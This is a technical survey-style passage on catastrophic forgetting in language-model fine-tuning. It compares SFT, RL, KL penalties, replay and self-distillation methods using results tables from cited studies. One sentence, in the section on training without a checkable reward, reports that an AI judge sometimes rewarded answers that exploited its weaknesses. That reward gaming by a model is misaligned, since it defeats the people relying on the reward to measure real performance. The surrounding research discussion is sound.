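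SFT can cause less forgetting than RL if its targets are close enough to the original model's outputs, as the toy task with odd and even digits showed. One ordinary SFT dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Shenfeld and colleagues built the *oracle* dataset, which led to less forgetting than RL, by taking the original network's probabilities for each image, removing the digits of the wrong parity, rescaling the rest and sampling labels from the result. In another run, SFT on labels from an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. In this task, the distribution of the labels mattered more than the training algorithm.

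### Results for Llama and Qwen

The earlier comparison of gain and drop used Chen and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B. Their results for Qwen 2.5 7B follow the same pattern, in percentage points:

| New task | SFT gain | SFT drop | REINFORCE gain | REINFORCE drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 6.4 | −0.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
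| Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 11.9 | −0.1 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

REINFORCE is an older, simpler form of RL that uses the reward directly, without comparing it to the group's average. Models trained with it usually learned less than those trained with GRPO, but they also forgot little. The largest drop was 7.7 points, for Llama 8B trained on IFEval, which was still much smaller than SFT's.

SFT also damaged performance in ordinary conversation. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4's, Llama 8B originally scored 41.6%. After training on the Countdown number puzzle, it scored 0.0% with SFT and 42.0% with RL.

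### One peak or two

Experiments show that RL forgets less than SFT, although a standard intuition about KL divergence suggests the opposite. SFT minimises forward KL from the target distribution, while RL with a KL penalty minimises reverse KL, which lets a model fit one peak, or *mode*, and miss the others. Chen and colleagues used simulations with bell curves to investigate why the experiments contradict this intuition.

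The target had a large peak at −3, representing old knowledge, and a small one at 3.5, representing the new task. In the first test, the model had a single peak that started near the old one. By the time its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, its overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.64 with forward KL and 0.70 with reverse KL, which fits the intuition that forward KL preserves more old knowledge.

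They then gave the model two peaks, a large one near the old target and a small one at 0.5. For the same gain, forward KL lost 0.12 of the old overlap, while reverse KL moved the small peak to the new target and left the large one almost unchanged. Forward KL's samples all came from the new peak, so the model could lower its loss by shifting probability away from the old peak. Reverse KL's samples came from the model itself, and at the start three-quarters of them came from its large peak.

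A language model already has many distinct behaviours, so the second simulation is probably the better analogy. But its result depends on where the model starts and how fast it learns. Training with forward KL used a learning rate 15 times higher than training with reverse KL, because the lower rate was too slow to reach the new peak. Training with reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when the small peak started farther from its target, so RL may offer less protection when the new task is very unlike anything the model already does.

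### Drawing new samples each epoch

The lemma suggests a cheaper method than RL. The trainer could sample answers from the original model once, keep the right ones and run SFT on them. Chen and colleagues tried this with five answers per prompt and two passes over the data. These were the drops in performance on other tasks:

| Model and method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
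| Llama 1B, samples drawn once | 6.9 | 34.6 | 25.3 |
| Llama 1B, GRPO | 1.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, samples drawn once | 3.0 | 14.0 | 19.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, GRPO | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Training on the model's own wording was not enough to prevent forgetting. The trained models also moved much farther in KL than models trained with GRPO, so they did not reach the nearby target that the lemma describes. The sampling error and drift described earlier may be one reason, since the model trained twice on at most five answers per prompt. Lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting, but the model then learned less, even with ten epochs.

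Sampling answers only once, before training, does not always cause this much harm. Wu and colleagues' self-output method also sampled them this way and caused little forgetting, but they trained with LoRA on a small set of Python problems.

Chen and colleagues found that refreshing the samples prevented most of the damage. Their procedure, called *iterative SFT*, is simple:

1. Sample answers to the training prompts from the current model.
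2. Keep the correct answers.
3. Train on them for one epoch.
4. Discard the old samples and repeat with the updated model.

With iterative SFT, two Qwen models matched or exceeded, at least approximately, the accuracy they reached with SFT on a larger model's answers on IFEval and MMLU, and they forgot little or nothing. Iterative SFT is more convenient than full RL because the model can generate each epoch's answers in one large batch. It is essentially Reinforce with 1–0 rewards and less frequent sampling. SFT on answers recorded during an RL run also worked fairly well, although the model learned slightly less and forgot slightly more than in the RL run.

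### Does reward variance explain it?

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) offer a competing explanation in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts images as well as text, on seven tasks in turn. On average, accuracy on a task ended 10.4 points below its best level with SFT and 2.3 points below with GRPO. On MMMU, a general test they did not train on, accuracy fell from 52.1% to 40.1% with SFT but rose to 54.2% with GRPO. However, the model learned some tasks less well with GRPO, finishing at 41.3% on medical images, compared with 62.2% with SFT. The learning rate was also ten times higher for SFT.

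They measure the *forgetting risk* of an update by its squared size, giving more weight to directions in which old answers are sensitive. Under their assumptions:

expected risk of an RL update = variance of the reward × risk of an SFT update + a small error

If the model is right with probability a, the variance of a 0-or-1 reward is a × (1 − a). This is at most 0.25, and it falls to about 0.05 when the model is right 95% of the time. A model trained with RL would then forget less because its updates are smaller, especially on prompts it already answers correctly almost every time.

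Two findings count against this as the main explanation. Reducing an update's squared size to a quarter is equivalent to halving the learning rate, and Chen and colleagues could not match RL's trade-off by lowering SFT's learning rate. GRPO, as Lai and colleagues define it, divides each reward difference by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the variance factor whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers. Yet GRPO caused about as little forgetting as RLOO, which omits this division (2.3 points against 2.1).

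REINFORCE and 1–0 Reinforce give every right answer a weight of 1, so the corresponding factor is a, which grows as the model improves. Models trained with either method still forgot much less than models trained with SFT. Reward variance may affect how fast RL changes a model, but the use of on-policy data explains more of the results.

### What a KL penalty adds

In Lambert's formulation of RL, training maximises the reward minus β times a penalty, usually reverse KL from the original model. With that penalty, the best possible distribution for a given prompt is:

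target(y) = p_θ*(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. With a 0-or-1 reward, every right answer gets the same multiplier, so the right answers keep their original proportions relative to one another.

Even a small penalty can favour one correct solution over another. In the earlier example, always answering correctly raises the average reward by 0.5. With β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.035 for the proportional solution and 0.15 for giving only the rarest right answer. The penalty therefore barely discourages learning the task, but it favours keeping the variety in the model's answers.

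Models can often go through RL with little forgetting, even without this penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues used none in the RL runs they compared with SFT. Chen and colleagues compared β = 0.05 with β = 0 and found similar trade-offs, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. When Lai and colleagues removed the penalty, average accuracy on the seven tasks fell only from 60.0% to 59.5%, but training became unstable and they had to restart it from earlier checkpoints. The resulting model also did worse on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture. It scored 74.2% when asked to reason before answering, compared with 88.5% for the model trained with the penalty and 86.6% for the original.

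The penalty therefore seems useful mainly for stability. But trainers usually compute it only on new-task prompts, and because it pulls the model towards the original, it can't protect skills the model learned later in the run.

### RL runs that do forget

Recent experiments with image-and-text models found much larger losses. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, trained Qwen3-VL models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters on navigation, medical questions or puzzles. The average over ten other benchmarks often changed little, because some scores rose while others fell sharply. In the worst case for GRPO, accuracy on the medical questions reached 99.8%, but the 2-billion-parameter model's score on CountBenchQA, a test of counting objects in pictures, fell by 67%. Its written reasoning remained fluent but no longer matched the pictures. The largest drop after SFT on the same task was 78.8%,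 so RL did only slightly better.

Kumar and colleagues suggest reporting the average change over the k worst-hit benchmarks, for every k from one to the total number of benchmarks. Picking the worst of ten scores exaggerates small losses, since some scores fall by chance, but a drop of 67% is too large to be due to chance.

A KL penalty was unreliable in these experiments. On Gemma 4 E2B, the largest benchmark drop was 13.4% with GRPO alone and 52.7% with the penalty added. On InternVL3.5-1B, the penalty reduced the largest drop from 56.6% to 25.6%. These were single runs at a fixed learning rate, so the exact differences are uncertain.

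Kumar and colleagues' own remedy, *content-free anchoring*, applies a preservation loss to sequences of random tokens. Before training, they run the original model over the sequences and record its average prediction at each position, expressed in the model's token-embedding space. During training, they penalise the model for moving away from those averages. Across the nine combinations of model size and task, the worst drop was between 0.1% and 9.1%, and the extra loss made each training step about 11% longer. This result is surprising, because Xin and colleagues recovered only 2% of what a compressed model had lost by training it on random tokens. However, Kumar and colleagues started with an intact model and only had to stop it from drifting.

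The choice of new task may explain why earlier studies found so little forgetting. Kumar and colleagues cite *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), which argues that pretraining largely covers the tasks in those studies. This fits Chen and colleagues' simulation, in which training with reverse KL caused forgetting when the target was far away. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, text-only models forgot far less than image-and-text models, so the largest figures may not apply to a chat model.

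Forgetting can also build up substantially over several RL stages. The *GLM-5* technical report (2026) describes cumulative damage to earlier abilities when each stage has a different objective. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) recommends starting with general stages, such as training on human preferences, and ending with specialised ones, such as mathematics and code. This order keeps the general stages from overwriting specialised skills. But *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) found that forgetting was worst when chat came first, so putting general stages first can expose chat behaviour to damage from later stages. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that a well-chosen order reduces drift but does not eliminate it.

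### Forgetting within a long run

A model can also forget during RL on a single fixed set of prompts. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the model's own progress changing its training data. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, they get the same reward, so under GRPO the prompt contributes no gradient.

Suppose the model writes eight answers per prompt and solves a certain problem 5% of the time. About 34% of its groups of eight will contain at least one right answer. If updates on other problems lower the success rate to 0.5%, only about 4% of groups will. The model then has few chances to recover, and at a low enough success rate it may never sample a right answer again.

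Shen and colleagues tested whether the changing data alone could cause forgetting. They recorded answers with above-average rewards from RL runs and used them for SFT, in their original order for one model and shuffled for another. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 51.9% of mathematics problems at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) after the ordered training and 59.4% after the shuffled training. The examples were identical, so their order must have caused the difference. On-policy data may protect a model's other abilities but still allow it to forget how to solve problems in the new task that it solved earlier in training.

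The remedy is to store correct answers from earlier in the run and add next-token loss on them with a weight of 0.1. Replay favours problems the model rarely solved when it last tried them. The table compares standard RL with RL plus replay. *Unrecovered loss* is the average gap, in percentage points, between a problem's best success rate during training and its final rate.

| Task and model | Accuracy | Pass@64 | Unrecovered loss |
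| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 34.4 → 41.3 | 68.8 → 75.5 | 17.5 → 4.5 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.2 3B | 19.7 → 19.9 | 42.7 → 57.8 | 7.7 → 1.7 |
| Code, Llama 3.2 3B | 60.5 → 59.6 | 69.8 → 77.9 | 9.1 → 6.6 |
| Letter-arithmetic puzzles, Qwen2.5 3B | 31.8 → 58.6 | 31.8 → 59.4 | 0.2 → 1.7 |

Replay improved pass@64 in all eight tested combinations of task and model. On mathematics and code, standard RL had raised ordinary accuracy but lowered pass@64 below the original model's, so the trained model had lost some solutions the original could occasionally find. On the puzzles, models trained with standard RL forgot little because they stopped learning early.

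A KL penalty was less effective than replay on mathematics, where there was little for it to preserve because the original model could not solve many of the problems. On code, the original model could solve nearly all the problems in 64 attempts, and the penalty kept most of that ability. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) also reports that previously solvable problems can become unsolvable during RL while overall accuracy rises.

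### Training without a checkable reward

Many datasets meant for SFT contain enough information to build a reward. A checker can compare final answers, run a program's tests or verify that a function call is valid, without requiring the model to match the reference answer's wording. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trained models to predict what would happen next in an environment. RL on this task caused less forgetting than SFT on nearly all the benchmarks. Another language model was less reliable as the judge, because it sometimes rewarded answers that exploited its weaknesses.

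If no automatic check is possible, people can select acceptable answers from fresh samples each epoch for use in iterative SFT. This is slow, but they don't have to write the answers themselves.

Another option is on-policy distillation, which replaces the reward with a teacher model. In *GLM-5*, the teacher's score for each token is:

ln(teacher's probability of the token) − ln(current model's probability of the token)

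If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the current model gives it 0.3, the score is +0.69, and training makes the token more probable. On average, this lowers the reverse KL from the teacher. The model therefore moves towards the teacher, and its behaviour can still change a great deal if the teacher behaves very differently from the original model.

*Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that a model showed forgetting when it learned from several specialist teachers in turn. Some changes in its scores came only from the answer format. After the first stage, the model scored 54.1 on BIG-Bench Hard when the scoring program accepted only boxed answers, and 61.2 when it also accepted answers in the tags the model had learned to use.

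If no suitable teacher is available, the model can act as its own teacher, with extra information in its prompt. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that this approach gives a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than GRPO does.

Training only on a model's own samples won't teach it something it almost never produces, such as a fact that is new to it. The trainer needs either a teacher model that has the fact in its prompt or a short stage of supervised fine-tuning to make the answer common enough to sample. That stage can also cause forgetting, so it still needs replay or another form of protection.

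## Using the model with extra context as its own teacher

RL needs a reward, but many datasets contain only questions and good answers. SFT can use those answers, but it also pulls the model towards someone else's wording. Self-distillation, as in Zhu and colleagues' method, can use them too, because language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt. A student copy of the model receives only the question, and training moves its predictions towards those of a teacher copy that also receives the answer.

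### The training loop

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, combine this idea with on-policy data. Their method, demonstration-taught self-distillation, shares the acronym SDFT with Yang and colleagues' rewriting method but works differently. It repeats five steps:

1. Give the student a question and sample one answer.
2. Give the teacher the same question, a demonstration (the good answer from the dataset) and an instruction to write a response of its own.
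3. Run the teacher over the student's answer and record its probabilities for every possible next token at each position. The teacher doesn't write anything.
4. Update the student so that its probabilities move towards the teacher's.
5. Move the teacher's weights slightly towards the student's.

Let x be the question, c the demonstration, θ the student's weights and φ the teacher's. The loss is the reverse KL from the teacher:

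loss = KL(p_θ(y | x) ‖ p_φ(y | x, c))

By the chain rule, this equals the sum of the next-token KLs along each answer, averaged over the student's answers. When computing the gradient, Shenfeld and colleagues treat the teacher as fixed and ignore how an early token affects which later positions the student reaches. The resulting estimator is slightly biased, but it was the most stable of the three they tried, and one answer per question was enough.

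In step 5, the teacher becomes a slowly moving average of the student:

φ ← (1 − α) × φ + α × θ

Here α is between 0.01 and 0.05.

Forward KL from the teacher at each token worked better than reverse KL. The student writes the answers in both cases, and only the comparison with the teacher at each token changes. One likely reason is that reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability, so it does less than forward KL to teach tokens the student would almost never sample. Suppose the student gives the right token a probability of 0.001 and a wrong one 0.999, while the teacher gives each 0.5. Forward KL pushes the right token's score up with a strength of 0.499, and reverse KL with a strength of only 0.007.

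### Why a demonstration can replace a reward

With a KL penalty, the best distribution for RL is the current model's distribution multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the reward. Shenfeld and colleagues assume that a model with the demonstration in its prompt already approximates this target. Solving for the reward then gives, up to a constant and a scale factor:

r(y) = ln p(y | x, c) − ln p(y | x)

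An answer gets a high reward if the demonstration makes it more probable. This is reasonable only if the teacher, which is the model with the demonstration in its context, answers correctly and stays close to the current model.

They tested both conditions on ToolAlpaca, a set of user requests that each require a particular tool call. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the examples without demonstrations and all of them with demonstrations. The researchers read 50 answers and found that the reasoning was sound and the final call was correct. The teacher was 0.68 nats from the original model, compared with 1.26 nats for a model after SFT on the same demonstrations. The teacher's distance was measured before training, so it doesn't guarantee that the trained student will end up equally close.

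### New skills, one at a time and in sequence

The main experiments trained the same Qwen model on chemistry questions, tool use or medical questions. The old-task score, which was 65.5 for the original model, is the average of six tests of commonsense, truthfulness, knowledge, instruction following and code.

| Training | Chemistry | Old tasks | Tool use | Old tasks | Medicine | Old tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
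| None (original model) | 32.1 | 65.5 | 42.9 | 65.5 | 30.1 | 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 | 53.4 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 35.5 | 60.2 |
| DFT | 54.8 | 60.2 | 64.2 | 60.8 | 36.2 | 64.0 |
| Demonstration-taught self-distillation | 70.2 | 64.5 | 70.6 | 65.4 | 40.2 | 65.4 |

The model learned the most and forgot the least with self-distillation on all three tasks. Self-distillation still caused one substantial loss that the average doesn't show. After training on chemistry, the IFEval score fell from 74.3 to 66.8, while the coding score rose. With SFT, the IFEval score fell to 35.3.

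The table shows the run with the best new-task score for each method. Gentler SFT would probably have forgotten less, but self-distillation also had the better trade-off when Shenfeld and colleagues plotted new-task accuracy against old-task accuracy.

They then trained one model on all three tasks in sequence. With self-distillation, it learned each task and kept its performance on the earlier ones. With SFT, performance on each task dropped once training on the next began.

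To test whether a good teacher was enough by itself, they also trained on fixed sets of answers written by the teacher, using either SFT or a KL loss. On tool use, both methods did better than SFT on the original demonstrations but worse than training on the student's own answers. This agrees with the evidence from iterative SFT that fresh samples help.

The method can also preserve long reasoning when the demonstrations contain no written reasoning. Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model trained to reason at length before answering, originally scored 31.2% on the medical questions. SFT on such medical answers lowered its accuracy to 23.5% and shortened its average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. Self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7%, and responses averaged 4,180 tokens.

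The teacher has to be good at learning from its prompt. On the chemistry questions, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model did worse with self-distillation than with SFT, while the 7-billion model did four points better and the 14-billion model seven points better. The method also did poorly at turning a model that answers directly into one that writes out its reasoning. Self-distillation needs about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and takes about four times as long, mostly because the student has to generate answers during training.

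### New facts

In another experiment, the model learned about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its training data ended. GPT-5 wrote questions and answers from about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles, and the teacher's prompt contained both the article and the answer. *Strict accuracy* requires every detail to be right. Indirect questions require the model to draw conclusions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

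| Method | Strict accuracy | Indirect questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next-token training on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| SFT on the questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Demonstration-taught self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| Original model with the right article in its prompt | 91 | 100 |

When the teacher's prompt contained the article without the answer, strict accuracy fell to 75%. The answer seems to help the teacher pick out the facts that matter for a question. These scores measure how well the model learned new facts. The forgetting results above come from the skill tasks, so a trainer adding facts this way still has to test whether the model kept its old abilities.

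Padmanabhan and colleagues avoid both the questions and the sampling. They use *context distillation*, which trains a model to behave without a certain text as it would with that text in its prompt. Earlier uses included building a fixed set of principles or a persona into a model. Here, the text is the beginning of a document:

1. Choose several sentences from the document.
2. For each one, run a frozen copy of the original model over the sentence with everything before it in the prompt.
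3. Run the student over the sentence alone.
4. Lower the forward KL from the frozen copy to the student at every token of the sentence.

If the first sentence of an article names a city's new mayor and the fifth describes the mayor's plans, the teacher can use the first sentence to predict the name in the fifth. The student sees the fifth sentence without the first, so it has to learn the connection between the name and the office. The student can process all the chosen sentences at once as long as they can't attend to one another, so each document needs only one forward pass through each model.

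The table shows multiple-choice accuracy on facts from synthetic news documents. Each method's result comes from its best run that stayed within the earlier limit of losing about five points per skill.

| Model | Original | Plain fine-tuning | Context distillation | IFEval change, plain | IFEval change, distillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.5 | 36.3 | 44.2 | −4.0 | −3.0 |
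| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.1 | 33.9 | 44.9 | −3.2 | −6.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 26.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | −3.0 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3 | 32.6 | 37.4 | −1.8 | −2.3 |

Context distillation taught more facts within the limit, but it did not consistently cause less forgetting than plain fine-tuning. The Llama model lost 4.9 points on code with distillation and none with plain fine-tuning. Distillation had a clearer advantage on Qwen-2.5-7B at the highest learning rate tested, where it taught more facts and the model lost 8.4 points on IFEval, compared with 14.9 with plain fine-tuning.

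None of this text came from the student, so a model can benefit from its own softened predictions even without on-policy data. Padmanabhan and colleagues did not compare their method with one that samples from the student during training.

### Feedback in place of demonstrations

*Self-distillation policy optimization* (SDPO), the method in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, needs no outside demonstrations. The student attempts a problem several times, and a checker tests each attempt. The teacher's prompt includes a correct attempt, if there is one, and any useful feedback, such as an error message. The teacher scores the student's existing answer token by token, as before.

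In one example, the student writes a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." With this feedback in its prompt, the model gives lower probabilities to a few tokens of the answer, near where the range has to change. GRPO would give every token in the answer the same advantage, so SDPO's training signal is much more precise. SDPO can also learn from error messages when every attempt has failed, whereas GRPO would have no gradient.

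For stability, SDPO usually replaces KL with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each of two distributions is from a mixture of both. SDPO tracks only the 100 most probable tokens at each position and the total probability of the rest, so it needs little extra memory.

The teacher's prompt should leave out some of the available context. Adding the student's own failed attempt made the teacher more likely to repeat it, and the student's accuracy after training was 44.5%, compared with 48.3% without the attempt.

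The retention test used Qwen3-8B, trained on programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The hard requests came from real users. A language model judged the answers to those requests, as well as the creative writing.

| Training | Programming (new task) | IFEval | Hard requests | Creative writing | MMLU-Pro | Old-task average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 27.9 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 | 43.5 |
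| SFT on the teacher's correct answers | 42.7 | 83.7 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 61.9 | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 82.2 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 62.3 | 41.8 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 83.2 | 12.3 | 11.1 | 62.9 | 42.4 |

The model learned considerably more with SDPO than with GRPO and forgot slightly less, but the 0.6-point difference in the old-task average is too small to show that SDPO protects old abilities better. All three methods hurt creative writing, and SDPO lowered the original score there by about a fifth. The test also covers only one round of training.

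### Four tasks in sequence

Longer sequences gave a much worse result. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order, with either GRPO or SDPO. They tested SDPO with a frozen teacher and with one that moved 5% of the way towards the student at each step. These are the scores after all four stages, with an average over ten tests:

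| Training | AIME | Science | Tool use | Coding | Logic puzzles | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 32.7 | 50.5 | 48.9 | 56.4 | 81.6 | 61.6 |
| GRPO | 57.3 | 61.9 | 57.7 | 64.7 | 89.5 | 69.9 |
| SDPO, frozen teacher | 34.4 | 70.7 | 9.9 | 61.8 | 72.2 | 52.6 |
| SDPO, moving teacher | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With the frozen teacher, SDPO learned mathematics faster than GRPO, reaching 56.4 on AIME after the first stage, but lost nearly all of that gain during the next three. Its science performance improved. Its tool-use score fell from 48.5 to 37.4 during the stage that trained tool use, so forgetting was not the only problem, and then fell to 9.9 during coding. With the moving teacher, the model collapsed in the third stage.

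The damage varied between models. Olmo-3-7B-Think's average score went from 46.0 to 45.6 over the whole sequence when trained using SDPO with a frozen teacher, while GRPO raised it to 59.9. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average fell from 51.6 to 11.6 after three stages of SDPO, and it was already much worse after the first stage. After three stages of SFT, it scored zero on every test.

The comparison is hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for SDPO and 10⁻⁶ for GRPO. With Adam, a tenfold increase lets the weights move roughly ten times as far per step. The higher rate may therefore explain some of the extra forgetting and larger weight changes they measured after SDPO. A high rate does not always cause much forgetting, since Shenfeld and colleagues saw little with rates chosen from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁵.

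The results also concern SDPO, not self-distillation from demonstrations. Both methods use on-policy answers and a teacher with extra context, and together the experiments show that these two features don't guarantee retention.

### The moving teacher

Updating the teacher lets it benefit from what the student has learned, but a teacher that follows the student closely can also pick up its mistakes. If a moving-average teacher takes a fraction α of its weights from the student at each step, the original weights make up (1 − α)^n of the teacher after n steps. Wang and colleagues used 50 steps for most stages, after which the original weights would make up 61% of the teacher with α = 0.01 and 8% with α = 0.05.

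The best speed for updating the teacher varied between experiments. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training with a frozen teacher was stable but the student learned less, while using the current student as the teacher made training diverge. In the SDPO programming experiment, the best accuracy was 36.1% with the current student as teacher, 48.8% with a frozen teacher, and 49.3% with a moving average (α = 0.01). When Wang and colleagues trained on mathematics alone, AIME scores were between 56.0 and 57.9 for α from 0 to 0.01, then fell to 52.7 at 0.02 and 34.4 at 0.05.

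They attribute the collapse to a feedback loop. If the student overuses a token, a fast-moving teacher soon gives that token more probability as well, and the next update reinforces it wherever it appears. During the tool-use stage, the collapsing model endlessly repeated the LaTeX command for a box. The mathematics and science prompts had asked for the final answer inside such a box, but the tool-use prompts required another format.

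Replacing tool use with coding in the third stage avoided total collapse, but the model's tool-use score still fell to 0.7. Excluding a random 75% of tokens from the loss raised the average after the third stage from 0.05 to 23.5, still far below the original 61.6.

Their remedy is to refresh the teacher occasionally and keep it fixed in between, which they call *restart-and-freeze*. Every ten steps, the teacher's weights become:

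new teacher = (1 − γ) × old teacher + γ × current student

With γ = 0.4, the teacher moves about as far in ten steps as it would with α = 0.05, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.40, but the student's target stays fixed for ten steps at a time. The table shows results after training on mathematics alone. The average also includes a second mathematics test and tests of science, logic and general knowledge.

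| Teacher | AIME | Average of five tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen | 56.4 | 71.9 |
| Moves 5% at every step | 34.4 | 65.3 |
| Moves 40% every ten steps | 55.0 | 71.8 |
| Becomes a copy of the student every ten steps | 57.5 | 72.9 |

The second and third rows show that the teacher's constant movement caused more of the damage than the total distance it moved. Periodic copying improved on the frozen teacher by only one point, so a frozen teacher is a sensible default for a short run. These figures don't show that restart-and-freeze would have fixed the four-task sequence.

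A stable teacher can still give poor targets. With a frozen teacher, including the written reasoning in the SDPO loss lowered the AIME score after mathematics training from 56.4 to 38.1. After tool-use training, however, it raised the score on a separate test of tool calls from 76.0 to 80.6. Wang and colleagues suggest that the results differ because tool-use reasoning is short and follows a fixed pattern, while long mathematical reasoning contains false starts and repeated checks that have little to do with whether the answer is right.

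### Interference with partly similar tasks

Wang and colleagues also examined which abilities declined after training on a single task. They used embeddings to measure how similar each test's questions were to the training questions. Scores mostly rose on very similar tests, mostly did not fall on very different ones, and fell most clearly on tests in between. They suggest that a partly similar task is close enough for the new training to affect it but not close enough to benefit.

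Scores on the science test GPQA, the main example, fell after SDPO training on each of the four tasks, by 1.3 to 4.2 points with a frozen teacher and by 4.6 to 7.1 with a fast-moving one. After GRPO training, they fell by less than one point each time. Scores on logic puzzles fell by 7.1 points after mathematics training but rose by 8.2 after science training.

The pattern is plausible, but four of the six listed cases of forgetting at middle distances come from GPQA. Something particular to GPQA could explain those four just as well as distance does. The pattern is still a good reason for a trainer to test neighbouring subjects, which are easy to overlook if all the tests are either close to the new task or very far from it.

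### When to expect retention

The lemma from *RL's Razor* helps reconcile the good and bad results. In the earlier example, the original model gave three right answers probabilities of 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The nearest distribution that is always right keeps those proportions and is 0.69 nats from the original, while one that always gives the third answer is 3.0 nats away.

Now suppose the demonstration uses the third answer, and a teacher with that demonstration gives the three answers probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The distance from the original model is:

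0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.15) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.05) ≈ 1.73 nats

The teacher is much closer to the original model than SFT's target is, but farther than necessary. Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this result for models that are right only some of the time. Among all distributions with the teacher's success rate, the one nearest to the original model preserves the relative probabilities of the right answers, and those of the wrong answers. The teacher's distance from the original model exceeds that minimum by its KL divergence from this nearest distribution. Self-distillation should therefore usually cause less forgetting than SFT on unfamiliar answers, but it may cause more than RL if the extra context favours one solution or format over others that work equally well. This prediction assumes that a larger KL divergence means more forgetting, which holds only loosely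 in language models.

*Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, 2026) explains the advantage over SFT differently. It models reasoning as a route through a network of states. Most steps are routine, such as rearranging an equation, and a few key steps lead from one idea to the next. The teacher's hint lists only the key steps, while an SFT example gives the whole route.

In this model, self-distillation changes the student's choices only at the points the hint mentions, whereas SFT changes them at every point on the route, including routine steps that older tasks also use. Later self-distillation provably never lowers the probability of a key step learned for an earlier task. With SFT, the probability of any old route that conflicts with the new task approaches zero as training continues. For example, if an old task has ten equally likely routes and four conflict with the new one,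 at most about 60% of the original success rate survives.

SFT has one advantage in this model. It can correct mistakes in routine steps, while self-distillation leaves them as they were.

The guarantee for self-distillation depends on strong assumptions:

- The original model already handles the routine steps well and occasionally takes each key step.
- The hint affects only the key steps.
- Related tasks never require different key steps from the same point.

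Uemura and Suzuki tested the mechanism in a language model by training Qwen3-1.7B on algebra and then probability. The model retained its algebra skills with self-distillation but forgot much of them with SFT. They built each hint to change the teacher at a single wrong step, and capped the change at 0.1 nats. The experiment therefore shows that small, local corrections can preserve old skills, but it does not show that every teacher with extra context will provide such corrections.

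The theory is consistent with the success of self-distillation from demonstrations if the demonstration mainly changes the teacher's predictions at a few important tokens. It gives less reason to expect the model to keep its earlier behaviour when the teacher's prompt contains a complete solution that affects wording and format throughout a long answer. If choosing the answer format counts as a key step, the switch from boxed answers to tool calls also breaks the third assumption. Since the theory compares self-distillation only with SFT, it can't explain why GRPO did better in the four-task sequence.

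### Habits that come from the extra context

The student can also learn to write as if it had the teacher's prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues found that students sometimes began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text..." or "Following the example...", although their prompts contained no text or example. Leaving the first few tokens of each answer out of the loss largely removed these openings without lowering accuracy. They describe this as a heuristic fix, and it doesn't cover similar phrases later in the answer. Counting such phrases in a sample of the student's answers is an easy way to check for the problem.

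The loss of expressions of uncertainty is harder to judge. A teacher with the solution in its prompt has little need for words like "Wait" or "Hmm", so its predictions may discourage the student from writing them, even on questions the student can't reliably answer. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* compares two answers to a chemistry question. The GRPO-trained model used 5,549 tokens, wrote "Wait" 25 times, repeated the same calculation four times and chose the wrong option. The SDPO-trained model chose the right option in 764 tokens without repeating itself.

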